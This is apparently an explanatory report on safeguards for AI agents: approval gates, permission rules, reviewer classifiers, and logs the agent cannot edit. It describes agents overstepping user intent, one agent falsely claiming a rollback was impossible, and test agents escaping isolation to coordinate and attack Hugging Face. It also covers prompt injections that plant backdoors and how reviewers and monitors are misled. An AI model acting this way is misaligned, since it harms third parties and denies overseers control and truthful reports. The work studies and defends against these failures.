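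AEGIS would probably not have helped much with the accidents described so far, because it looks for text that resembles an attack. The command that deleted Lemkin's data, `npm run db:push`, resembles none of the attack techniques in the paper's list, so AEGIS would presumably have let it run unless somebody had written a policy for it. If the support agent cancels subscription 4183 when the customer meant 4182, pattern matching can't distinguish the wrong command from the right one.

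Yuan and colleagues also state that AEGIS does not cover calls made outside the libraries it modifies. If an agent writes a script and asks to run it with `python cleanup.py`, AEGIS checks that command. It does not check any requests the script then sends to a database or cloud provider, because they don't pass through those libraries.

### OpenKedge, a gate in the credential

A script like this would fail if the machine it ran on held no useful key. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, April 2026), a protocol that builds on that idea, gives the agent no standing permission to change anything. The agent has to propose each change, and if the system approves, the agent receives a temporary key made for that change.

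Suppose an agent that manages servers on Amazon Web Services (AWS) classifies one as unused and plans to shut it down. Under OpenKedge, the agent first submits an *intent proposal*, a structured statement of the intended result. Instead of relying on the agent's description, the system then looks up which other services depend on the server and how much traffic is arriving. A policy engine compares the proposal and this information with written rules, then approves, rejects or escalates the proposal.

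If the answer is yes, the system writes an *execution contract*, C = (a, R, T), where *a* is the permitted action, *R* is the resource it may affect, and *T* is when the permission ends. For the server, *a* would be "terminate", *R* would be that server's unique name on AWS, and *T* would be perhaps a few minutes away. AWS's token service then issues a short-lived identity whose permissions match the contract. If the agent uses that identity to try to terminate a different server, AWS rejects the request, whether the agent was confused, hijacked or running an unchecked script.

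He and Yu write their rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. Their sample rule is for a system that records whether businesses are open or closed. The rule forbids an agent from updating a business's status if the owner changed it less than an hour ago and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. The trust score is a number between 0 and 1 based on the agent's past performance. Because the rule applies only when both conditions hold, an agent with a score of 0.85 could overwrite a change the owner made one minute earlier, unless another rule prevented it.

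The tests were simulations. The policy engine rejected an agent's proposal to terminate a server that looked unused but had other services depending on it, and it rejected a plan to reduce capacity during peak traffic. He and Yu also submitted 10,000 proposals at once, repeated the run, and got the same contracts, logs and final state each time. Evaluating a policy took 11 milliseconds on average, and the system handled up to 3,200 changes a second, which is fast enough for practical use. Preventing real outages would depend on someone having written a rule that covers the relevant fact. He and Yu had written such rules for both scenarios, and they name the reliance on hand-written rules as a limitation.

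OpenKedge is not designed to protect against someone who breaks the cryptography of its log, or against an administrator who changes the infrastructure directly. It also does not try to prevent prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. He and Yu assume that such attacks will succeed and rely on the narrow key to limit the damage. A hijacked agent can still propose a harmful action that the rules happen to permit and receive a valid key for it.

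The contract (*a*, *R*, *T*) specifies an action, a resource and a deadline, but not the action's other arguments. For example, permission to resize a group of servers does not specify how many servers should remain. The contract also doesn't limit how often the agent may act before the deadline, and the system checks the context before it approves the action, not when the change is made.

### What an approval has to be tied to

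These gaps can turn a sensible approval into an outage. Suppose a website runs on ten servers and needs at least six at night and nine during the day. At 02:00 an agent proposes the command "remove 3 servers". An engineer checks the traffic, sees that seven will be enough, and approves.

The cloud provider removes three servers, but the connection drops before its reply arrives. The agent gets a timeout error, assumes the command failed and sends it again. The approval is still on file, so the gate allows the second command. Four servers remain, two fewer than the site needs even at night, and customers start to see errors.

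Or suppose the agent's program crashes after the approval but before it has sent anything. Someone restarts it at 09:00, and it picks up where it left off. The command runs once, as intended, but leaves the site with seven servers when it needs nine.

In both versions, the command that ran matched the one the engineer approved character for character. Tying an approval to the exact arguments is necessary, but it would not have prevented either outage. The approval also has to be tied to the state of the system, a time limit and a single use.

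Unless an approval is tied to the exact arguments of a call, an agent can get approval for one call and run another. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), the successor to OpenKedge, gives the example of an agent that has permission to take a test server out of service and presents the same permission for a production database server. The gate can prevent this by storing the approved call and running only that, or by comparing digital fingerprints of the approved call and the one the agent submits. Similarly, European payment rules have long required that the code confirming an online payment be valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

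Many agent tools do not yet meet this standard. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested the approval steps in widely used agent software. Of the eight mechanisms where they could measure whether a call can change between approval and execution, three kept the approved call fixed, one did so partly, and four allowed it to change. A team can often fix this in its own code, but a developer who just switches on the built-in approval step may not know about the problem.

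The person approving a call must also be able to read its arguments. mast's *approval* (2026) documents a write gate in version 0.4.0 of mast, an open-source system for running agents. Later versions do not include this package. An operator could approve a group of changes with one answer, but only if every argument was short enough to appear in full. If mast had to shorten one, it asked for approval of each call separately, on the reasoning that nobody can approve text they have not seen.

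When an operator approved a group of changes, mast could also record the state at the time by running a read-only lookup for each change. It repeated the lookup just before making the change. If the number of running copies of a service had gone from 3 to 5 in the meantime, mast cancelled the approval and requested a new one, showing what had changed. A developer has to specify a lookup for each tool because the software cannot determine which one is relevant. For the website, the lookup would need to cover the traffic as well as the number of servers, because in the 09:00 version there were still ten servers and only the traffic had changed.

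Something can still change between the lookup and the action. He and Yu close this gap by including an expected version number in the request. In one indivisible step, the target system compares that number with the current version and makes the change if they match, or refuses if they don't. This works only if the target supports it, and only for one resource at a time. Suppose a service has three servers and needs two, and two agents have each received approval to take a different server offline. Each approval is correct and up to date, but together they leave only one server running. He and Yu acknowledge that KedgeFlow does not handle this case, and that handling it would require the agents to reserve capacity from a shared pool.

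**An expiry** puts a time limit on an approval. This is cruder than a state check, but it needs no knowledge of the system. mast's default was ten minutes. Its documentation explains that an approved change normally runs within seconds, so the limit rarely interferes, and that ten minutes is still much shorter than the hours it takes an operator to forget what they agreed to. This limit would have stopped the restart at 09:00. The documentation also warns against very short limits, because people who repeatedly have to approve the same thing learn to do it without reading.

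Each approval should work only once, so the gate has to mark it as used before sending the command. If the gate waits for confirmation and the reply is lost, the approval stays open, which is how the website lost its second three servers. If several copies of the gate are running, they need one shared record, or two of them may accept the same approval at the same moment. In He and Yu's test of such a record, exactly 82 of 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 permissions succeeded. Agent software also often saves its progress so that it can recover from a crash. In five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested, restoring an earlier save also restored the approval, and the action ran twice.

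If the approval is used up before the action runs and the reply then goes missing, the agent cannot tell whether the change happened and has no permission to try again. KedgeFlow records the result as unknown and does not restore the approval. The next step is to query the target to find out whether the change happened, and a retry needs a new approval. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language for agents, also uses up the permit even when the attempt fails. This caution is unnecessary for a command that is safe to repeat. If the agent had proposed "set the number of servers to 7", sending it twice would have done no harm, although running it at 09:00 would still have done harm.

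*Agenra* also shows how strictly a permit can be tied to what was approved. If an agent has approval to send a summary and then generates the summary again, the old permit no longer works, even if the new text is identical. This is safe, but each unnecessary refusal means someone has to answer another prompt.

The tests by He and Yu ran on one computer, with a simulated target and a scripted agent. They show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how well it would work in a large company. One test used a deliberately lax policy that approved taking a server out of service when that was a bad idea, and KedgeFlow carried out the action exactly as approved, once, and on time.

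## Who decides at the gate: rules, people or another model

KedgeFlow's lax-policy test shows that a gate can work as designed and still let a harmful action through because the decision behind it was bad. That decision can come from fixed rules, a person or a reviewer model. Fixed rules are predictable because the same request always gets the same answer. A person may know something nobody wrote down, for example that the sales team is about to show the system to a customer. A reviewer model can compare every request with the conversation, and it checks the four-hundredth as thoroughly as the first. Most agent products now combine the three.

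### What fixed rules can express

A policy engine can only apply conditions that software can check, such as "refuse any command that starts with `git push --force`". Engineers can test such a rule in advance, and an argument hidden in an email can't change its result. But much of what people want to forbid doesn't fit this form. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions that developers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, with the product's built-in permission rules. An automatic classifier found a matching rule for 16.6% of the instructions, but this was an overestimate, since a manual check supported only about 35% of the matches. "Never commit secrets" is a typical instruction that the rules can't express, because a permission pattern can match a command, a file path or a web domain, but whether a file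 holds a secret depends on its contents.

People also write rules that are far too broad, often to get rid of prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some shell commands run without asking. Five percent allow every shell command, and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as broad. The post doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the same habit among people at OpenAI who use its coding agent, Codex. One settings file they found always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, a command that starts another Codex agent with the safeguards off.

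Rules in everyday language might suit people who don't write software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 US residents who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about an out-of-scope action, they approved it 67% of the time. Overall, 60% of the out-of-scope actions ran in this group, compared with 40% in a group that had no rules and decided on every action separately.

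Yan can't explain why the people with rules were more lenient. Yan also added some of them to the study later, without random assignment, although the result was similar without these participants. Still, "ask" only postpones the decision, even though it looks like a cautious middle option.

### Approval fatigue

People gradually stop paying attention when a gate asks them about everything. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and in August Anthropic reported 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless. The rejection rate for plans is more telling, since users reject 39% of those Claude Code presents. People evidently do push back when shown a proposal they can follow, though many of these rejections are presumably about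 the design of the work and not its safety.

Some users give up deciding. Anthropic found that 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide, for example because it only asked to run `python3 setup.py`. A few reports fall into both groups.

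A product that learns from past approvals can make this worse. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners checked a request depended on its risk, but also on time pressure and their trust in the agent. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since the user may just have been tired.

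### How Claude Code's reviewer model works

Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a separate model call that decides whether an action may run. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without this check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them. A fast first stage gives only a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through the same information step by step and makes the final decision. The agent receives the reason for a block and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user.

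Unlike a fixed rule, the classifier can compare an action with the request. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control, and the classifier caught the mismatch. A rule against assigning that role would sometimes block legitimate work, because the role might be fine in another task.

In March 2026 Anthropic published three tests of its classifier. The full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted while trying to help. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the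 ordinary calls, about twenty times as many as the full classifier.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted something that resembled the user's permission without checking whether it covered the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a forced push that overwrites the project's history.

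Another problem is that some actions never reach the classifier. Ji and colleagues stress-tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 36.8% of the state-changing actions in that test were in-project file edits, which auto mode allows without review. When the expected command-line tool was missing, the agents often got the same result by editing a file.

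### Anthropic's August 2026 study

Anthropic then compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered. The classifier judged the same commands.

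The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
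| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone and 76 points more than the person alone. People caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too.

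Even early in a session, testers blocked only about 17% of the planted commands. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop suggests fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the command.

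There are good reasons to doubt that 13.6% applies elsewhere. Anthropic ran the study on its own product, and it benefits when agents work for longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a database was deleted, so a developer guarding a live system would presumably look harder. But the testers also knew that they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. These problems make the exact numbers uncertain, but only a much larger flaw could explain away a gap of 75 points.

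The classifier's 11% miss rate here is lower than the 17% in March, but the planted commands in this test were clearly dangerous. The March actions came from real sessions in which Claude had overstepped while solving the user's problem, so each one resembled the legitimate work around it. The small March sample is probably the better guide to how often the classifier misses the accidents that agents actually cause, although the classifier may have improved since then.

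Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. With manual approval, 6.3% of flagged sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both percentages also exclude unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged minor cases more often in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if serious harm was just as common.

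Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also looked for ways past the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### OpenAI's Auto-review

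OpenAI released a similar reviewer, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox and needs approval only for actions that reach beyond it. With Auto-review, a second agent answers those requests instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user therefore had three interruptions instead of 720, though the proportions depend on how a team sets up its sandbox.

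Seven denials aren't enough to tell whether the 713 approvals were right, so Trębacz and colleagues also measured the reviewer's *recall*, the share of dangerous cases it caught, using mostly synthetic cases. Recall was 90.3% for overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, and 99.3% for prompt injection. The prompt injection figure covers only three kinds of attack: running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, which the researchers say is mainly because the reviewer judged the missed cases not serious enough to block. On the hard version of a benchmark called MonitoringBench, the reviewer rejected at least one action in 96.1% of cases.

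They also write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". In their attack tests, people and AI systems found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

The two companies disagree about what a reviewer should see. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer that sees a short transcript, including the agent's visible messages and tool results, and can also look things up itself. Anthropic removes the agent's messages because they might lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and tool results because attackers hide instructions in them. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. But without them, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether that name came from a real query or the agent made it up.

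An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs tested both products on 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence for Anthropic's classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. Without Auto-review or the sandbox, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so the two together stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

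### Should a model judge a model?

A reviewer model may share the faults of the agent it reviews, or judge it too leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility on ten models. Each model rated the same action both in a fresh conversation and as a follow-up to the conversation in which the action appeared as the model's own work. The follow-up ratings were often more favourable. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed an attacker's hidden instructions when it gave its rating as a follow-up. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and 0 in the original one.

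However, telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came mainly from the action's position in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had just generated the action. This is a good reason not to ask an agent "are you sure that's safe?" but a much weaker reason not to use a separate reviewer, and both Anthropic and OpenAI use a separate call. A separate reviewer could still share the agent's blind spots, since a fresh copy of a model has the same gaps in its knowledge.

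Hostile text is a harder problem because a web page that misled the agent may also mislead a reviewer that reads it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* concludes that a model exposed to such content should not make the final decision on how risky a request is. Fixed rules should decide that, and a model can add its assessment. To address the same problem, Anthropic hides tool results from its classifier and designs the classifier never to approve a certain category of actions, including sending secrets outside.

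Some decisions that look like poor judgement happen because the reviewer lacks information. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project `clean` deletes only the build files, but in another it deletes the source code and its whole history. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which will happen. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs each command in a sandbox first and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves them and restores the earlier state if not.

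Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool destroyed a file, each paired with a safe task that used the same command. A reviewer that saw the full conversation but no report allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe ones. With the report, the same model allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the safe ones. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but they ran it with another company's model as the classifier, so this result doesn't measure the product as Anthropic ships it.

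The same tests support keeping the reviewer separate from the agent. In a rival system, the agent itself saw a summary of the changes after each command and could undo them. Harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks, mostly because the agent never undid anything. However, Caper can rehearse a deletion but not an email or a payment.

The objection is most serious when an agent deliberately hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review offers no protection against such an agent, because it could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place. Anthropic points out that a classifier that judges actions can stop a harmful one even if the agent conceals its reasons. This helps only when the action looks harmful by itself.

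### Which decisions to keep for people

The usual compromise is *risk-tiered approval*, in which the possible damage determines who decides. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* proposes three tiers. An agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, notifies an operator of medium-risk ones, and waits for a person's approval of anything high-risk or irreversible. For the shop's support agent, a team that also has a reviewer model might divide the work like this:

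| Proposed action | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Rule: allow | It changes nothing |
| Cancel the subscription a customer named | Reviewer model | The answer is in the conversation |
| Delete the customer table | Rule: deny | No support task needs it |
| Email every customer | Person | It is rare and nobody can undo it |

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for running scientific computations with agents, lets agents read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without approval. They need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, because they could otherwise change their own permission settings. They also need approval to submit a computation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. A separate "autopilot" setting removes all these confirmations, so the protection depends on the user leaving it off.

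Asking people less often should reduce fatigue, but that alone won't make them good reviewers. Even when fresh, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. In another part of Yan's study, a reviewer model passed all seven out-of-scope actions on to 44 people, as a tiered system should, and they approved 142 of the 308 requests. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since a user is entitled to extend a task, and most people were happy for the agent to call the airport about a flight. Excluding that action, they still approved 40% of the requests, although no real money or private data was at stake.

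A person's decision also depends on what the approval request shows. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers requests such as sending `report.csv` to an approved auditor. The user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with raw invoices. Volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, 32.5% when they saw the user's original instruction and a full log of events, and 24.2% when they saw the same facts with a sentence stating the consequence. The drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be chance, since only 20 people saw each version. The better-informed volunteers also rejected slightly more legitimate requests.

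This kind of review takes about 33 seconds per decision when the prompt states the consequence, compared with 16 seconds for the conventional prompt. At 33 seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's example would take a person more than six and a half hours, while the three that Auto-review left over would take less than two minutes. A reviewer model can therefore make careful human review practical, even if it adds little to a person's judgement on any one request.

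AWS recommends that a review request include the proposed action, its data sources, its possible consequences and the agent's reasoning. That reasoning could mislead a person, just as Anthropic feared it would mislead the classifier. Hossain and colleagues build their consequence statement only from recorded events, not from the agent's own account.

Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. None of these studies tested people in that role who see only a few well-explained requests a day about a system they are responsible for, so the case for relying on them is partly a guess. A team could test its own reviewers much as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a dangerous request that will never run.

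## Monitoring that the agent cannot edit

Someone who approves an action has only a prediction of what it will do. The agent's own report is the easiest way to find out what it did, but that report can be false, as when the Replit agent claimed that a rollback was impossible. Monitoring provides a report from another source, but few sources are completely independent of the agent, and a log that is good evidence after one kind of failure may be useless after another.

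### Four questions about a channel

The agent's permissions and credentials, including any credentials it finds while working, determine whether it can alter the monitoring channel, regardless of its instructions. Altering the channel includes editing or deleting stored records and switching off the recording.

If an agent can choose what is sent to the record, protecting the record afterwards only preserves whatever the agent put there. *The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest*, an essay on accountability for agents, makes this point about companies that copy their agents' logs into a secure central store, which keeps the logs safe but can't show that they were accurate when they arrived.

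A logging program that runs on the agent's machine stops when that machine crashes, and investigators often most want the records from the last few seconds before a crash. Sending each record to another machine immediately solves most of this problem. The receiving system should also raise an alarm when records stop arriving, because the agent may be idle or the logging program may have failed.

Monitoring is more trustworthy when someone other than the agent's developer administers it. If the developer who runs an agent can also edit its log, the log can't settle a dispute between that developer and a customer. Agents also often work with their developer's credentials or come across them, as in the PocketOS case, so an agent may be able to switch off anything its developer can.

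The essay sets a stricter standard than these questions do. It treats the agent and the platform it runs on as a single actor, and rejects any record that either of them produces. How independent a source needs to be depends on whom the reader has reason to doubt. The essay's standard makes sense for a regulator who doubts the company, but it rules out too much for a company that only doubts its agent. The harness is ordinary software, and its log is good evidence about the agent as long as the agent can't change the log or the harness.

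### Five sources compared

Take the shop's support agent again, which should cancel one subscription but leaves out the `WHERE` clause and cancels all 52,000.

| Source | Can the agent alter it? | Can the agent choose what is sent? | Does it fail with the agent's machine? | Does someone else run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harness log | Depends on where the file is | Partly | Yes, unless copied at once | Rarely |
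| Network or tool gateway | No, if on a separate server | Only by taking another route | No | Usually |
| Operating-system tracing | Only with administrator rights | Very little | Yes, unless copied at once | Sometimes |
| Target system's log | Not with a narrow credential | Very little | No | Usually |

The agent truthfully tells the customer that the subscription has ended but leaves out the other 51,999. The statement fails all four tests, though it still gives an investigator a claim to check.

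The harness log is much better here because it contains the full SQL command and the database's reply, "52,000 rows updated", which are enough to reveal the mistake. Ordinary code writes this log, so the model can't leave out a call. But if the agent puts the same command in a script and runs `python cancel.py`, the harness records only that line and whatever the script prints. Since the agent wrote the script, it has decided most of what the log will contain.

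A tool gateway records the command on a different machine. A network gateway usually records less, often just an address, a time and an amount of data, because programs encrypt the contents. That can still be enough to raise an alarm. Neither gateway records commands or traffic that bypass it.

Operating-system tracing also covers the script, because it follows the programs the agent starts. It records that Python ran, which files Python opened and where it connected, but not that the connection was used to cancel a subscription.

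The database's own log records each change, whichever program made it. But if the agent shares a credential with the shop's nightly scripts, the log attributes all their changes to the same user. Giving each agent its own credential fixes this. An agent with administrator rights on the database could also turn off the logging, which is a reason to limit its credential's permissions. When the agent changes another company's system, the agent's owner may never get to read that system's log.

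### A log in the agent's own account

The harness log is the hardest of the five to classify, because many coding agents run on a developer's laptop under the developer's own user account. The harness and the agent's shell commands both run under that account, and an operating system normally grants access to files by account. If the harness writes its log to the developer's home directory, a shell command from the agent has the same access to the log as the harness and can delete it. Marking the file read-only doesn't help, because a command running as the file's owner can remove the mark.

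This log does badly on the four questions. The agent can edit it, and may also be able to change the settings that switch logging on. The agent can't control what the harness first records, but it can change the entry a second later. Logging stops when the laptop stops, and Dana is the log's only administrator.

A log that the agent can edit is still useful after most accidents. An agent that misreads an empty query and deletes a table has no reason to alter the log, so Dana can find the exact command there. The log is weak evidence if the agent has tried to hide something, and it can also be lost by accident. If Dana asks the agent to free some disk space, it might reasonably delete a folder of old logs, and a mistaken command that erases the home directory also erases any log stored there.

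The cleanest fix is to run the agent's commands under a second account, or in a container that has no access to the log folder. Another is to send each entry immediately to a server where Dana's account can add records but not change or remove them, though the agent could still use Dana's credential to send false entries. Some harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex, can already export their records. The harness should also log each command before running it, so that a command that crashes the laptop is still recorded.

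The log is still not independent of Dana. If her employer wants evidence about her as well as the agent, someone else has to run the server.

### The gap between events and reasons

A log of tool calls and the operating system's records can both be accurate and still not reveal an attack. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is supposed to tidy up some code but reads a web page with hidden instructions and adds a backdoor, a concealed way into the program. The log shows that a script ran successfully, and the operating system's records show a shell process writing to a file. Both would look the same if the agent had only tidied the code. Zheng and colleagues call this disconnect between stated intentions and low-level events the *semantic gap*.

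The AgentSight tool records an agent's activity from outside the agent's program. It uses eBPF, a Linux kernel feature that lets an administrator run small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. One set of probes copies the messages between the agent and its model where the encryption library holds them as plain text. Another set records new processes, opened files and network connections.

AgentSight then matches events to messages by checking whether the event's process descends from the agent's process, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply from the model, and whether a file name, address or command in the reply appears in the event. A second language model reads the combined record and reports anything suspicious.

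In a test with Claude Code, AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average. Zheng and colleagues also tested it on an attack in which a hidden instruction on a web page got an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and a second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. This was a single attack designed by the tool's developers, who give no figure for false alarms during ordinary work.

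The kernel boundary is tamper-proof, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, only while the agent lacks administrator rights on the machine. The matching also has gaps. If an agent schedules a job for midnight, the system's scheduler launches it hours after the model's reply, so at least two of the three clues would presumably fail. Toyoda and colleagues' test of ActPlane showed that running in the kernel does not guarantee full coverage either.

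Even when the events and messages are matched correctly, the events deserve more trust. They show what happened, while the messages show what the model wrote beforehand, which may be a poor guide to the real cause. In the shop's case, the messages would show that the agent meant to cancel one subscription. This would help an engineer decide whether to look for a coding mistake or an attacker, but the shop would still have to restore 51,999 subscriptions.

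### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an internal software server, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

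OpenAI had no shortage of records. It stored transcripts of what the agents did and of the reasoning they wrote along the way. Their messages, more than 70,000 of them, stayed on the server where they had left them. Its security tools also raised alerts. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists three early signs:

- In late May, an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
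- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the server had gone down under the agents' activity, responders found an administrator account on it that nobody had authorised. They took the server offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

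According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or what it meant. One team had seen it about six weeks earlier, and other responders had connected it to the test eight days before.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. According to The Decoder, it had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's forensic analysis reconstructed about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intrusion had affected any of its data.

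On 19 July an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the internal server. The next day, responders found the first evidence linking the activity to Hugging Face, which was a set of Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that it had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

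The information needed to understand the attack was split between two companies. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack but had not traced it to a test at OpenAI. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, in which some of them openly discussed attacking Hugging Face, but was not monitoring it in a way that raised an alarm. The Indian Express reports that the agents went on for two months without anyone realising what they were doing, but OpenAI's own timeline shows that people there noticed part of it three times.

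OpenAI has since added sensors on the machines that run its agents and expanded its automatic monitoring of their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote very openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would catch a different one. Chain of thought also does poorly on the second question, because the agent writes it.

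A new rule for staff may matter more. When a severe alert arrives, they now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 27 June the alert worked and the responders correctly identified its source, but they let the test continue.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine the agents' behaviour. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important without the report noting it. The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. They also could not question the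 model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

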